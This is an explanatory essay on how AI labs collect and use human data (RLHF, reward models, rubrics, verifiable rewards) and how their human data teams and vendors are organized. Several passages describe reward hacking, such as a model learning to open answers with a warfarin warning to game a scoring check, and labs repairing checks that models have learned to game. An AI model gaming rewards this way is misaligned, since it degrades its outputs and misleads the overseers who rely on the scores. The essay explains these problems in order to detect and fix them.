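# Human data teams in AI labs and the case for keeping people in the loop of model development

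## What is human data, and where does it enter the making of a model?

Human data is material that people produce to train or test an AI model: judgments about its answers, example answers, test tasks, and guides for scoring the results. The people who write, compare or score are called annotators (researchers often say "labelers", and some companies say "crowd workers"). Outside companies called vendors recruit many of them. An AI lab's human data team plans what data to collect, commissions it, checks it and delivers it to the researchers who train the models.

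Models can now write example answers and grade one another, and on many tasks they do as well as the people a lab would hire to correct them. Whether labs still need people, and which people, depends on what a person contributes at each stage of developing a model, and this varies greatly between stages.

### Pre-training

A language model's training starts with pre-training, in which the model guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) throughout an enormous corpus of text and adjusts its internal parameters to guess better. People wrote most of that text, but the term human data does not cover it because they wrote it for their own purposes. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure about the model Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include web pages, licensed collections, physical texts that the company acquired,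 chats from users who allowed their use, and synthetic data, meaning examples that other models generated. The summary also lists preference data without giving a figure, but its volume is almost certainly tiny. People who contribute at this stage mostly decide what to leave out or provide labels for the filtering software.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines post-training as all the training after this first pass over mostly web text. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, is a good example to follow because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes each human contribution in detail.

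Ouyang and colleagues began with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. Given the prompt "Write a story about a wise frog", an annotator writes the story, and training makes the model more likely to produce that text. The annotators also had to write most of the prompts, because customers at that time rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. Half of the answers to the annotators' own prompts were 18 tokens or fewer, perhaps a dozen words.

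*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already pointed out that imitation makes no distinction between an invented fact and a harmless synonym, and that it pulls the model toward bad demonstrations as well as good ones. Imitation also requires someone who can do the task, and people can often recognize good work they could not produce.

Hence the preference comparison, a record of which of two outputs an annotator judged better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than they gave absolute scores. For InstructGPT, annotators saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and put them in order. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so rankings on some 33,000 prompts yielded a far larger number of comparisons.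 (A model can do the comparing as well, in which case the result is AI feedback.)

### How comparisons become a training signal

No team can compare every answer a model might give, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the annotators would choose. Its predictions then serve as scores for answers that nobody has read.

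*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, annotators rank some outputs. Second, if several people judged the same output, the team combines their judgments, for example by majority vote. Third, the team trains the reward model on the results. Fourth, it uses the reward model to train the language model. Stiennon and colleagues had little to combine in the second step because they usually collected only one judgment per pair, to get through more pairs.

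The third step is where judgments turn into numbers. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores with people's choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Chess ratings work on the same principle, as Christiano and colleagues note. The gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

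Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 0.73 probability that an annotator will choose A. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln(0.27), or 1.31. Training then shifts the scores to reduce the loss, widening the gap if the annotator chose A and narrowing it if the annotator chose B. The push is about 2.7 times as strong for B, the less likely choice.

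Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73. If annotators split 73 to 27 on pairs like this one, 1.0 is the most accurate gap for the reward model to learn. Their disagreement then appears as a small difference between two scores, which is easy to overlook.

In the last step the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become likelier. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels at all. People's judgment reached the model only by way of the reward model. The researchers also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that they had trained on demonstrations, so that in its basic form the quantity to maximize was

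$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and the two π terms are the probabilities that the new and old models give to that answer. The constant β sets how strong the penalty is.

The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates the annotators' judgments. Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when a summarization model is optimized more and more strongly against a reward model. Annotators found that the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher scores from the reward model went with lower ratings from people. Christiano and colleagues ran into a related problem when they gathered all the feedback at the start of training. An agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally over and over. They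 concluded that human feedback has to be collected during training, not only beforehand. In that test, though, the preferences came from a program that used the game's own score, so the experiment supports collecting fresh feedback but doesn't show whether a person has to give it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a later method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. It replaces r with a measure of how much more likely the language model has become to give an answer than it was at the start. Annotators do the same work under both methods.

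### Rubrics, automatic checks and simulated workplaces

A bare comparison records which answer won, but not why. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an output. Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators a simple one for the accuracy of a summary. A completely wrong summary scored 1, one with no false or misleading statements scored 7, and one that contained anything the original post did not mention, however small, scored at most 5. A weighted rubric for a medical question might add five points for telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, add two for asking when the pain began, and subtract four for guessing at a drug dose. After a doctor writes the rubric once, other annotators, or a model acting as an AI judge, can apply it to thousands of answers.

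For some tasks, a program can compute the training score, which is then called a verifiable reward. For example, a model might be asked to write a function that counts the days between two dates. A program runs the function on twenty test cases and gives a reward of 1 if the function passes them all and 0 otherwise. A proof checker can score mathematical proofs in the same way. Nobody has to read the answers, but a person or a model has to supply the problem and the check, and the reward is only as reliable as the check. If none of the twenty cases spans a leap day, a function that ignores leap years can still get a reward of 1.

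Both kinds of score can be used inside a reinforcement learning environment, the setting in which a model acts and receives its reward. InstructGPT's environment presented one customer prompt, took one answer, returned one score and stopped. Newer environments imitate a workplace and run for many steps. One might contain the inbox, ledger and supplier list of an invented company. The model's task might be to find an invoice the company paid twice and request a refund by email. A program checks that the model flagged the right entry in the ledger, and a rubric covers the tone and content of the email. The human data here is the whole scenario. Someone who has worked in an accounts department can plant a realistic duplicate payment because they know what one looks like when the two invoices carry slightly different numbers.

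### Testing and release

People also supply the evidence on whether training worked. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators compare models on prompts from customers whose data was kept out of training. The annotators preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. The researchers had told annotators to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but for this test they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Someone in the lab has to make such choices when collecting human data.

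People now take part in testing in more ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes crowd workers who select preferred answers, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke the model into misbehaving. Human scores also provide a baseline for the model's results. On a test of virology questions with images, experts averaged 0.221 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. On a task of modeling and designing RNA sequences, the comparison group was 57 people from the field whom the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had tested since 2018. These human scores came from earlier work, and Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks on Opus 5. It left out expert probing sessions and trials with human participants, reasoning that Opus 5 did not go beyond a model it had already assessed.

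People weigh all this evidence when they decide whether to release a model, and they can decide against a general release. Anthropic, for example, decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

### From generalists to specialists

The first annotators in this line of work needed no special knowledge. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task and had them compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A robot task took 700 comparisons and an Atari game 5,500, at three to five seconds each. The researchers estimated that five hours of this work at the US minimum wage cost about 36 dollars, close to the 25 dollars they spent on computing. They trained a robot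 to do a backflip, a new behavior, using their own feedback, making 900 comparisons in under an hour.

Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues moved to text. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts from annotators found through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendors Scale and Lionbridge. They thank 36 contractors by name in the paper, and one of the 21 who answered a survey held a doctorate. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI. They screened candidates for agreement with the researchers, skill in answering sensitive prompts, and ability to spot offensive or upsetting text. They did not screen for subject knowledge, and none of the 19 people who answered a survey had a doctorate. For the final test, the researchers instructed annotators to settle borderline cases by asking themselves which output they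 would rather receive from a customer assistant, a question almost anyone can answer about a story or a polite email.

Far fewer people can answer that question about a proof or a treatment plan. As models improved, labs shifted work from generalist raters to specialists such as programmers, mathematicians, lawyers and physicians; xAI, which develops the Grok models, reorganized its annotators this way in 2025. Academic studies use specialists too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model answers to mental health prompts. The paper also cites findings that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to tune a model for a specialized task. With so few examples, each expert's judgment has a large effect on the result.

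The shift changes the annotator's role. Coyne describes three such roles. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about something, or represent the public with some authority to decide. Stiennon and colleagues used annotators in the first role. They defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired people because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. If a contractor disagreed with them, they could read the summary and decide who was right, but a researcher with no medical training cannot check a psychiatrist's rating that way.

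### Two senses of "human in the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop" often refers to someone who approves the decisions of a system already in use. For example, a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, and an officer has to sign before the refusal goes out. The officer judges one case at a time and does not change the model. When an annotator compares two answers about loans, however, the comparison may change how the model treats all applicants.

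The debate over human data concerns people in the annotator's position, who shape a model while it is in development. A human is in the loop, in this sense, when a person's judgment is a required step in training, testing or releasing the model. A lab may buy a great deal of human data that it could do without, so buying the data does not by itself put a human in the loop. The boundary between annotators and users is not always clear. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions when a user presses a feedback button or otherwise agrees to it, so a customer who marks an answer as bad briefly does an annotator's work without screening or instructions.

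## What does a human data team do?

Labs write papers about their training methods but seldom about the staff who obtain the human data, so most of what outsiders know about these teams comes from job postings. A posting is good evidence of what an employer wants done, but it doesn't show that the work succeeded. Parts of it are also meant to sell the job, as when Anthropic tells applicants in *Data Operations Manager* that the operations they build will "directly determine" how well its models perform.

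### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Program Manager, Human Data* describes a human data team that runs data campaigns, each of which collects a particular kind of data for a research need. The team also generates synthetic data and gathers signals from inside OpenAI's products, perhaps through feedback buttons. Because the same team commissions human judgments and produces synthetic data, it is in a good position to compare the two.

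Program managers on the team work with the researchers, the vendors and the annotators, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers. They find out what the researchers need, write the instructions, define success, and calibrate the trainers so they all apply the same standard. Once data comes in, they assess it and tell the trainers what to change. OpenAI asks for only a year or two of relevant experience and warns that the job includes some "grunt work", though the salary starts at $207,000.

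A research program manager works closer to the research. In *Research Program Manager, Human Data Campaigns*, OpenAI wants this person to decide with researchers what data to collect and how to measure its quality, build dashboards that track each campaign, and leave daily operations to program managers and vendors. The campaigns serve safety work as well as products such as ChatGPT.

Other staff handle the tools and the contracts. Engineers build the systems for collecting feedback, labeling data and running evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Research*. OpenAI also advertised a separate purchasing job, *Strategic Sourcing*. OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Human Data* (2026) describes other managers, who connect research plans with the data outside suppliers offer. The work was less settled in 2024, when OpenAI assigned managers to separate research areas and told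 applicants that the team was still "writing the playbook" for collecting data.

### Anthropic

Anthropic spreads similar work over more teams. Its data operations managers are responsible for everything from a researcher's request to the finished data, in areas including RLHF, safety and the use of software tools. The 2025 version of the *Data Operations Manager* posting gives Anthropic's most concrete list of duties: turning researchers' needs into project specifications, writing labeling instructions and training materials, dealing with vendors day to day, and reviewing data. Anthropic wanted people who could analyze information "line-by-line". By July 2026 the title had become *Data Operations Manager, Human Data*.

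Some managers specialize. Anthropic's posting for a *Research Operations & Strategy Lead, Coding & Cybersecurity Data* calls for someone who knows Python and can pick contractors able to judge code and find security flaws. Its posting for a *Data Operations Manager, Knowledge* covers data for reasoning and knowledge tasks and for two safety groups, Safeguards and the Frontier Red Team.

Several engineering teams are responsible for the annotators' working environment. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Human Data Interface* belongs to a team that builds the screens on which vendors' workers write and compare answers. Anthropic's *Product Management, Human Data Platform* also covers simulated environments, and requires the product manager to sit in on annotators' sessions to learn what they find difficult. A newer team, which Anthropic describes in *Software Engineer, RL Data*, builds reinforcement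 learning tasks and the isolated computer systems in which the model attempts them.

Human data teams also manage outside experts. *Program Operations Manager, Human Data*, a job posting from Anthropic, lists clinical pharmacists, securities lawyers, physicists and philosophers among them. The manager guides each expert from an accepted offer to productive work, grants access to internal systems, and reconciles Anthropic's records with those of the company that supplies the workforce. A weekly report covers how many experts there are, how long they take to become productive, how much help they ask for, and which fields have too few of them. Anthropic says in the posting that it is still building these processes while the volume of work exposes gaps in them.

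### Other labs

In 2024 Google DeepMind advertised a less divided job, for a research engineer on its Gemini Human Data team who would collect data from human raters, set the quality standards, train the model on the results and measure whether it had improved. Someone who does all four can trace odd behavior in the model to odd habits among the raters more easily than people in separate departments can. Google's posting *Senior Product Manager, Gemini Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) favors applicants who have managed dataset curation or generated training environments.

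Meta's *Research Data Program Manager* (2026) closely resembles the OpenAI role. The manager runs annotation programs for Meta's Superintelligence Lab from start to finish, is responsible for detailed instructions and quality metrics, and helps choose vendors. xAI's *Human Data Manager* designs projects with the engineers who build the models and measures how the data affected the models. The engineer in xAI's *Human Data* posting passes knowledge between the technical staff and the tutors, as xAI calls its annotators, and helps forecast how much human data the company will need.

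### From a weakness to a pilot

The duties in these postings form a sequence, which an invented project can illustrate. Suppose a model that checks patients' medication lists reports every drug interaction it finds. On one list, a hurried doctor may miss the dangerous interaction, between the blood thinner warfarin and an antibiotic that sharply raises the risk of bleeding, because the model mentions eight minor ones first.

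Someone first has to notice a weakness in the model. Microsoft AI's *Member of Technical Staff* includes failure mining, the search for cases where a model does badly, as a stage in the cycle that produces its training data. The program manager in Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Model Evaluations* builds dashboards that show test scores during training, so that staff can step in early if a score looks worrying. Researchers then decide whether the weakness deserves a project, but they can be wrong about its cause. For instance, if the test of medication advice gives credit for completeness, the test is rewarding the long answers, and the lab should fix it before paying any pharmacists.

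Researchers and the data manager next write the specification together. It defines what annotators will produce (demonstrations, comparisons or a rubric), how much, and what would count as success. An instruction to put the most important drug interaction first is ambiguous, because one pharmacist may take "important" to mean the most severe harm and another the most likely one. The manager can spot that ambiguity but shouldn't resolve it alone. The mix of cases also matters, because a thousand medication lists from elderly heart patients would meet a volume target but teach the model little about children.

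A pilot tests the specification at low cost. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Reward Models Platform* mentions two kinds of pilot. Researchers run experiments on human data before adding it to a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model), and they try new rubrics on small models before using them on large ones.

A pilot can catch a flawed rubric. Suppose the first rubric gives one point for each real interaction that an answer names. An answer that names only the dangerous interaction scores 1, while a rambling answer that lists eight minor interactions before the dangerous one scores 9. Training on this rubric would strengthen the fault that the project set out to remove. A second rubric might give five points for naming the dangerous interaction and subtract one for every minor interaction placed ahead of it. The short answer would then score 5 and the rambling one −3. The researchers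 decide whether the pilot went well enough to continue, though a small model may not exploit a loophole that a larger one will.

### Recruiting, calibrating and collecting

Recruitment starts with deciding who counts as an expert. Hospital and retail pharmacists, for example, see different patients, and someone with a doctorate in pharmacology may never have dispensed a drug. Researchers have to make this choice, because a vendor given a loose description will usually find people who match it but may still be wrong for the task. Later problems are often mundane. Experts wait for an account, can't open the tool, or appear in the vendor's records but not the lab's, which is why Anthropic has someone to run onboarding and access.

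To calibrate the pharmacists, the manager might give them all the same twenty medication lists, compare their rankings and discuss the cases where they differ. Some differences come from bad instructions, and rewriting a sentence removes them. Others are real disagreements between competent people, and training the pharmacists to agree on these makes the data more consistent but less informative. Choosing which differences to remove is one of the most consequential decisions in the project, and the person making it often knows less about drugs than the pharmacists do.

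During collection, the pharmacists work through the lists, and both the interface and the way they are paid affect what they produce. If an answer runs to three screens and the buttons are at the top, people will compare only the openings. If the lab pays by the task, they earn more by working quickly. Anthropic judges its human data platform by how long a new project takes to launch, the quality of the data, and the measurable effect on evaluation scores. Launching sooner can lower data quality if the team does it by testing its instructions less.

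### Review

Reviewers decide which work to accept, return or throw out. OpenAI's program managers and Anthropic's data operations managers both do some of this themselves, and vendors often check work before the lab sees it. Anyone can see that a pharmacist left a field empty, but it takes another pharmacist to notice that the wrong drug interaction was ranked as dangerous. Specialist data therefore needs specialist reviewers, whose time is scarce. One project Anthropic offers its reinforcement learning data engineers is to design a review that lets "a busy expert" check a task in under five minutes.

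Tasks with an automatic score need another kind of review, because a model can earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose the program that scores medication answers checks whether the first sentence names the dangerous drug, and in most training cases that drug is warfarin. A model could learn to open every answer with a warning about warfarin, which would raise its score but make its advice worse.

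Anthropic's list of typical projects for the same engineers includes repairing quality checks "that a model has learned to game" and making tasks behave correctly over millions of attempts. At that scale, even a scoring error that affects one attempt in ten thousand can matter, because if the model can trigger the error, training rewards the behavior that triggers it and makes that behavior more common. Reviewers who read a sample at the start would see almost none of this, so they have to keep reading what the model does during training. So Anthropic expects its engineers to read transcripts as well as write code.

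Anthropic's job posting *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator* shows that the same worry extends to rubrics. The engineer builds office tasks with domain experts and crowd workers, and has to develop rubric scoring that maintains its quality without inviting reward hacking. This evidence shows that Anthropic treats the problem as routine work and hires for it, but not how often the labs succeed.

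### Delivery and the check on the model

Researchers now decide whether the accepted data goes to training, evaluation, or partly to each, and they need to keep the two portions separate. If a medication list appears in both, a high score may only show that the model has memorized the case. Data can also become outdated during collection. If collection takes three months, the pharmacists may have spent that time correcting faults that the newest model no longer has.

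The last step is to find out whether the model improved. The cleanest method is to train one version with the new data and an otherwise identical version without it, then give both the same test. Suppose that on 200 held-out lists, the version without the data gets 62% right and the version with it gets 68%, a difference of 12 lists. If the two versions' errors are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in five. With 2,000 lists, the same six-point gap would almost certainly reflect a real difference. A lab that tests on only a few expensive expert cases may therefore be unable to tell whether its expert data helped.

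Several labs assign this check to a specific role. At Anthropic, the evaluations program manager is responsible for standardizing how staff produce results and compare them across model versions, which includes running new tests on old models to provide a comparison. Google DeepMind expected its engineer to combine metrics and experiments with "eyeballing test data", and to decide between conflicting qualities. For example, the shorter medication answers might be safer for hurried doctors but less useful to pharmacists who want the full list. No test score can settle whether that is an improvement, so whoever defined success at the beginning has to decide.

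### Project Marlin

In June 2026, Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* described a real project of this kind, in which about 1,000 software engineers were giving feedback on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The vendor Snorkel AI ran the project under the name Marlin. The article is based on interviews with contractors and on Snorkel's project guidelines. Neither company responded to the reporters' questions.

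An engineer first chose a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project, from a list of thousands on GitHub. The engineer then created a pull request, a proposal to change the code, and wrote a prompt telling the model what to do. Two models each returned code, and the engineer chose the better result without knowing which model versions were being compared. Follow-up prompts tested whether the models kept track of the conversation. Snorkel ran its own approval process and sent some submissions back for more work.

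In one task, the engineer asked for clearer code for storing a system's information about its own runs, without any change in how the product worked. Another task concerned MLflow, an open-source machine learning platform that downloads extra software packages when it loads certain models. An attacker could hide a command in the text that specifies a package, so the fix had to block such commands while still allowing the legitimate options. The guidelines required engineers to judge the code on correctness, security, reliability and maintainability.

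A program could check some parts of these tasks but couldn't easily check others. Automatic tests can check whether the reorganized system gives the same outputs as before and whether the MLflow fix blocks a list of known attacks. Someone who would have to maintain the new code should judge whether it is clearer. According to one contractor, the point of the project was to make the code simpler and more maintainable, so Anthropic seems to have been paying mainly for the part that tests don't cover.

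Two contractors said they received 280 dollars per Marlin task and that a task took about an hour. Business Insider reports that the vendors Scale AI and Mercor typically pay software engineers up to 110 dollars an hour. Marlin pays by the task, though, so an engineer who has to spend a second hour revising a submission earns 140 dollars an hour. If each of the 1,000 engineers completed ten tasks, their pay would total 2.8 million dollars, before Snorkel's fee. Christiano and colleagues' comparisons of video clips cost about a cent or less each, so a Marlin task cost tens of thousands of times as much.

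This design makes mistaken preferences hard to catch, and spending more money doesn't fix that. Each engineer invents a task and then judges the answers to it, which has the advantage that the judge knows exactly what the request meant. But no two engineers judge the same pair of outputs unless Snorkel or Anthropic arranges it, so a mistaken preference looks just like a sound one, and catching it depends on the approval layer. Snorkel's reviewers could check that a prompt was realistic and that the engineer gave reasons. To check the choice itself, they would have to read both versions of the code, which is most of the work the engineer had already done.

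The Marlin example shows the middle of a data project clearly but little of its start or end. The contractors saw the instructions, the tasks and the vendor's reviewers. They did not see the Anthropic staff who chose the weakness, or what happened to the comparisons afterwards, and Business Insider reports no measurement of whether Claude Code improved.

### Judgment, logistics and automation

Much of the work in these postings is logistics: opening accounts, chasing approvals, scheduling, reconciling records with a vendor, and counting who is available. Errors here delay a project or expose confidential data, but they seldom change what the model learns. The labs want their staff to automate much of this logistical work. Google DeepMind's *Program Manager, Post-Training Operations* tracks approvals, handles access requests, and writes scripts to automate such processes. Anthropic expects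 the manager of its expert program to improve or automate whatever is going badly, and to use AI tools as a core part of the job, for tasks such as drafting messages and cleaning data.

Other duties require judgment. Someone chooses which weakness to work on, defines success, decides who is an expert, distinguishes careless disagreement from honest disagreement, and weighs a gain in one quality against a loss in another. Writing instructions looks like clerical work, but it also requires judgment because a single ambiguous word can mislead a thousand annotators. Part of purchasing does too, since the cheaper of two vendors may supply less experienced pharmacists.

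Automation has started to reach these duties too. Anthropic wants its reward model engineers to automate the assessment of reward quality, including by building software that detects reward hacks, and to cut days of manual experiments to hours. The team that makes reinforcement learning tasks aims to take hours instead of days to turn a rough idea into a task that passes its quality checks. Models already do much of the drafting, and engineers on the team spend some weeks tuning prompts until a model's output is good enough.

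The expert's part in that process gets smaller. A pharmacist who once spent an afternoon writing a task may now spend five minutes reviewing one that a model drafted and software has already screened. This review keeps a human in the loop only if the task can't enter training without the pharmacist's approval and five minutes is long enough to find what is wrong with it. A pharmacist might spot a wrong dose in seconds. Finding a scoring rule that a model will learn to exploit after 100,000 attempts is harder, and pharmacists have no special training in it.

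## Why do labs keep such teams when outside vendors supply the workers?

Most of the pharmacists, programmers and lawyers who produce expert data never join the lab that uses it. A vendor finds them, checks their credentials, pays them and delivers their work to the lab. This arrangement suits a lab that needs two hundred pharmacists for six weeks and none afterwards. In principle, a lab could even buy finished data through a purchasing department and have no human data team.

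A vendor doesn't know what the model gets wrong or which of its faults matter to the lab. It earns more when the lab orders more, so it is a poor judge of whether the last order was worth the money. Vendors also often sell to the lab's competitors. Someone inside the lab therefore has to decide what to buy and check what arrives. Labs differ on where to place these people and whether to employ the annotators too.

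### Central teams and separate contracts

Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that OpenAI has a central data team that manages its vendors. Researchers told Palazzolo that Anthropic has tried many vendors, and that individual teams or even single researchers there often sign their own contracts. Such contracts are worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars.

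A central team can see what the whole lab is buying. If two research groups both want tax returns with planted errors, the team can place one order, ask for a lower price and apply one standard of quality. It can also keep a record of which vendors delivered bad work. The drawback is that researchers are further from the workers. A researcher who has spent a week on a strange failure has to explain it to a manager, who explains it to a vendor, who explains it to an accountant, and the details that made it strange may be lost.

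A researcher with a separate contract can talk to the accountant the same day and change the instructions after seeing ten examples. Small contracts are also a cheap way to try an unknown vendor. But the lab may pay twice for the same tax returns, and every additional vendor learns something about what the lab is working on.

Anthropic's job postings suggest more central organization than Palazzolo describes. By September 2025 Anthropic was hiring for a Human Data Operations team that worked across several research teams, and in 2026 its data operations managers still handled the vendors. Anthropic may have centralized as its orders grew. But the postings don't show who signs with vendors, so researchers may still choose a vendor and sign for a small trial, with the data team taking over once the trial becomes a project.

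Anthropic builds the tool that vendors' workers use, so its researchers can decide exactly what those workers see. This probably also makes it easier to change vendors, since a new vendor's workers can log in to the same tool.

Labs sometimes change vendors abruptly. In June 2025 Meta hired away the chief executive of Scale AI and took a 49% stake in the company. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, reports that rival labs left because they no longer trusted Scale to be neutral. Demand tripled overnight at Handshake, a job site for graduates that had begun selling expert data that year. Some of Scale's customers later came back, and in September its interim chief executive said the company was working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A lab can only leave a vendor this quickly if it holds its own instructions, rubrics and quality records, and if its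 own staff know how to run the projects.

### xAI's own annotators

xAI employs many of its annotators directly, while its rivals typically rely on contractors from outside firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Annotators on the payroll can get to know a model's habits over months, put questions to the engineers directly, and work on unreleased models without a second company seeing them. The lab has to recruit them itself, though, and when its needs change it has to retrain them or dismiss them.

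In September 2025 the annotation team was the largest at xAI, with about 1,500 people in its Slack channel. Its new leader, Diego Pasini, had the staff take tests that would determine their future at the company. The tests covered science, coding, finance and medicine, as well as Grok's personality, content safety and red teaming (adversarial testing). Then, late on a Friday night, xAI emailed at least 500 people to dismiss them. According to Pavithran's *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*, which recounts Business Insider's reporting, the company told them it no longer needed most generalist tutors, and membership of the channel fell to just over 1,000. xAI promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until November 30, but cut off their access to its systems the day it dismissed them. Asked for comment, the company pointed to a post saying it would increase its team of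 specialist tutors "10X", according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI fires hundreds of data annotators*.

xAI kept recruiting into 2026, seeking accountants, scientists, bankers and even comedians. In early March it laid off more people, both inside and outside the training organization, and in April its head of medical, legal and scientific training left. *Elon Musk's xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok 'AI Tutors'* (Bhowmik, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report from June 3, 2026, that xAI had paused hiring specialists. People with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that xAI did so because its human resources department could not keep up with the number of applicants, and they did not expect the pause to be permanent. Six days after the report, an engineer from SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, replaced Pasini. The team still included hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's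 xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

The freeze reportedly happened because xAI had more applicants than it could process, a recruiting problem of the kind other labs pay vendors to handle. That doesn't suggest xAI had lost interest in experts. Other buyers wanted more experts in 2026. Julia Hornstein and Cory Weinberg of The Information reported in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion later in the year.

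However, the sequence is weak evidence that experts are worth the money. xAI clearly came to believe that specialists were a better use of its budget than generalists, but none of these reports mentions anyone measuring whether the specialists improved Grok more.

It is also unclear whether xAI kept its promise to increase its number of specialists tenfold, because the size of the original team is unknown. If xAI had 50 specialists in September 2025, the hundreds of experts it had the next June would roughly fulfill the promise. But if most of the 1,000 people left in the Slack channel were specialists, the promise implied nearly 10,000, far more than xAI had.

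xAI has since found another source of expertise inside the merged company. In August 2026 Elon Musk told SpaceX employees that Grok would learn from internal company data, including their own contributions, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*. Like the text used in pre-training, an engineer's notes on a failed valve are not human data in the strict sense, but they record expert judgment on real problems, and no vendor can sell them.

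### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, a vendor founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals for several competing labs. In late March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library for connecting applications to AI models. The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026), and they collected passwords and access keys from the machines that ran them. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Fortune, 2026).

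The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web, relying on court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. By late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The exposed material included biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers, which can easily show the lab's task as well.

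It is less certain how much the hackers learned about the labs. Unconfirmed reports said they had obtained some customers' datasets and information about secret projects. The Next Web, citing Wired, reported that the breach may have revealed how labs select data, what they tell annotators to do, and how they plan model training. Mercor did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the hackers' claims.

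Meta stopped its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, Anthropic made no public comment on its exposure, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage. In July Mercor was telling potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among its top customers, Weinberg and Hornstein of The Information reported in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. It was also seeking a $20 billion valuation, twice what investors had agreed to nine months earlier, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Three of the four labs apparently decided that Mercor's experts were worth the risk or could not be replaced quickly.

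### What task designs and rubrics give away

A rival could learn far more about how a lab trains its model from the lab's data orders than from using the released model. The orders specify what the lab thinks its model does badly and what the lab would count as doing it well.

Suppose a lab orders 3,000 tasks in which a model reconciles hospital invoices with insurance payments. Anyone who sees the order can guess that the lab plans to sell to hospitals, that its current model makes mistakes with invoices, and roughly when it hopes to fix them. If the rubric subtracts ten points whenever the model contacts an insurer without permission, they also learn that the model will be able to send messages by itself and has probably done so when it shouldn't have.

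A vendor can learn something even from the number and type of workers a customer requests. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. According to Dzieza and Field, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, took the request as a hint that the whole industry was turning to specialist data. When the engineers complained about missing pay, Foody bypassed Scale and became its competitor.

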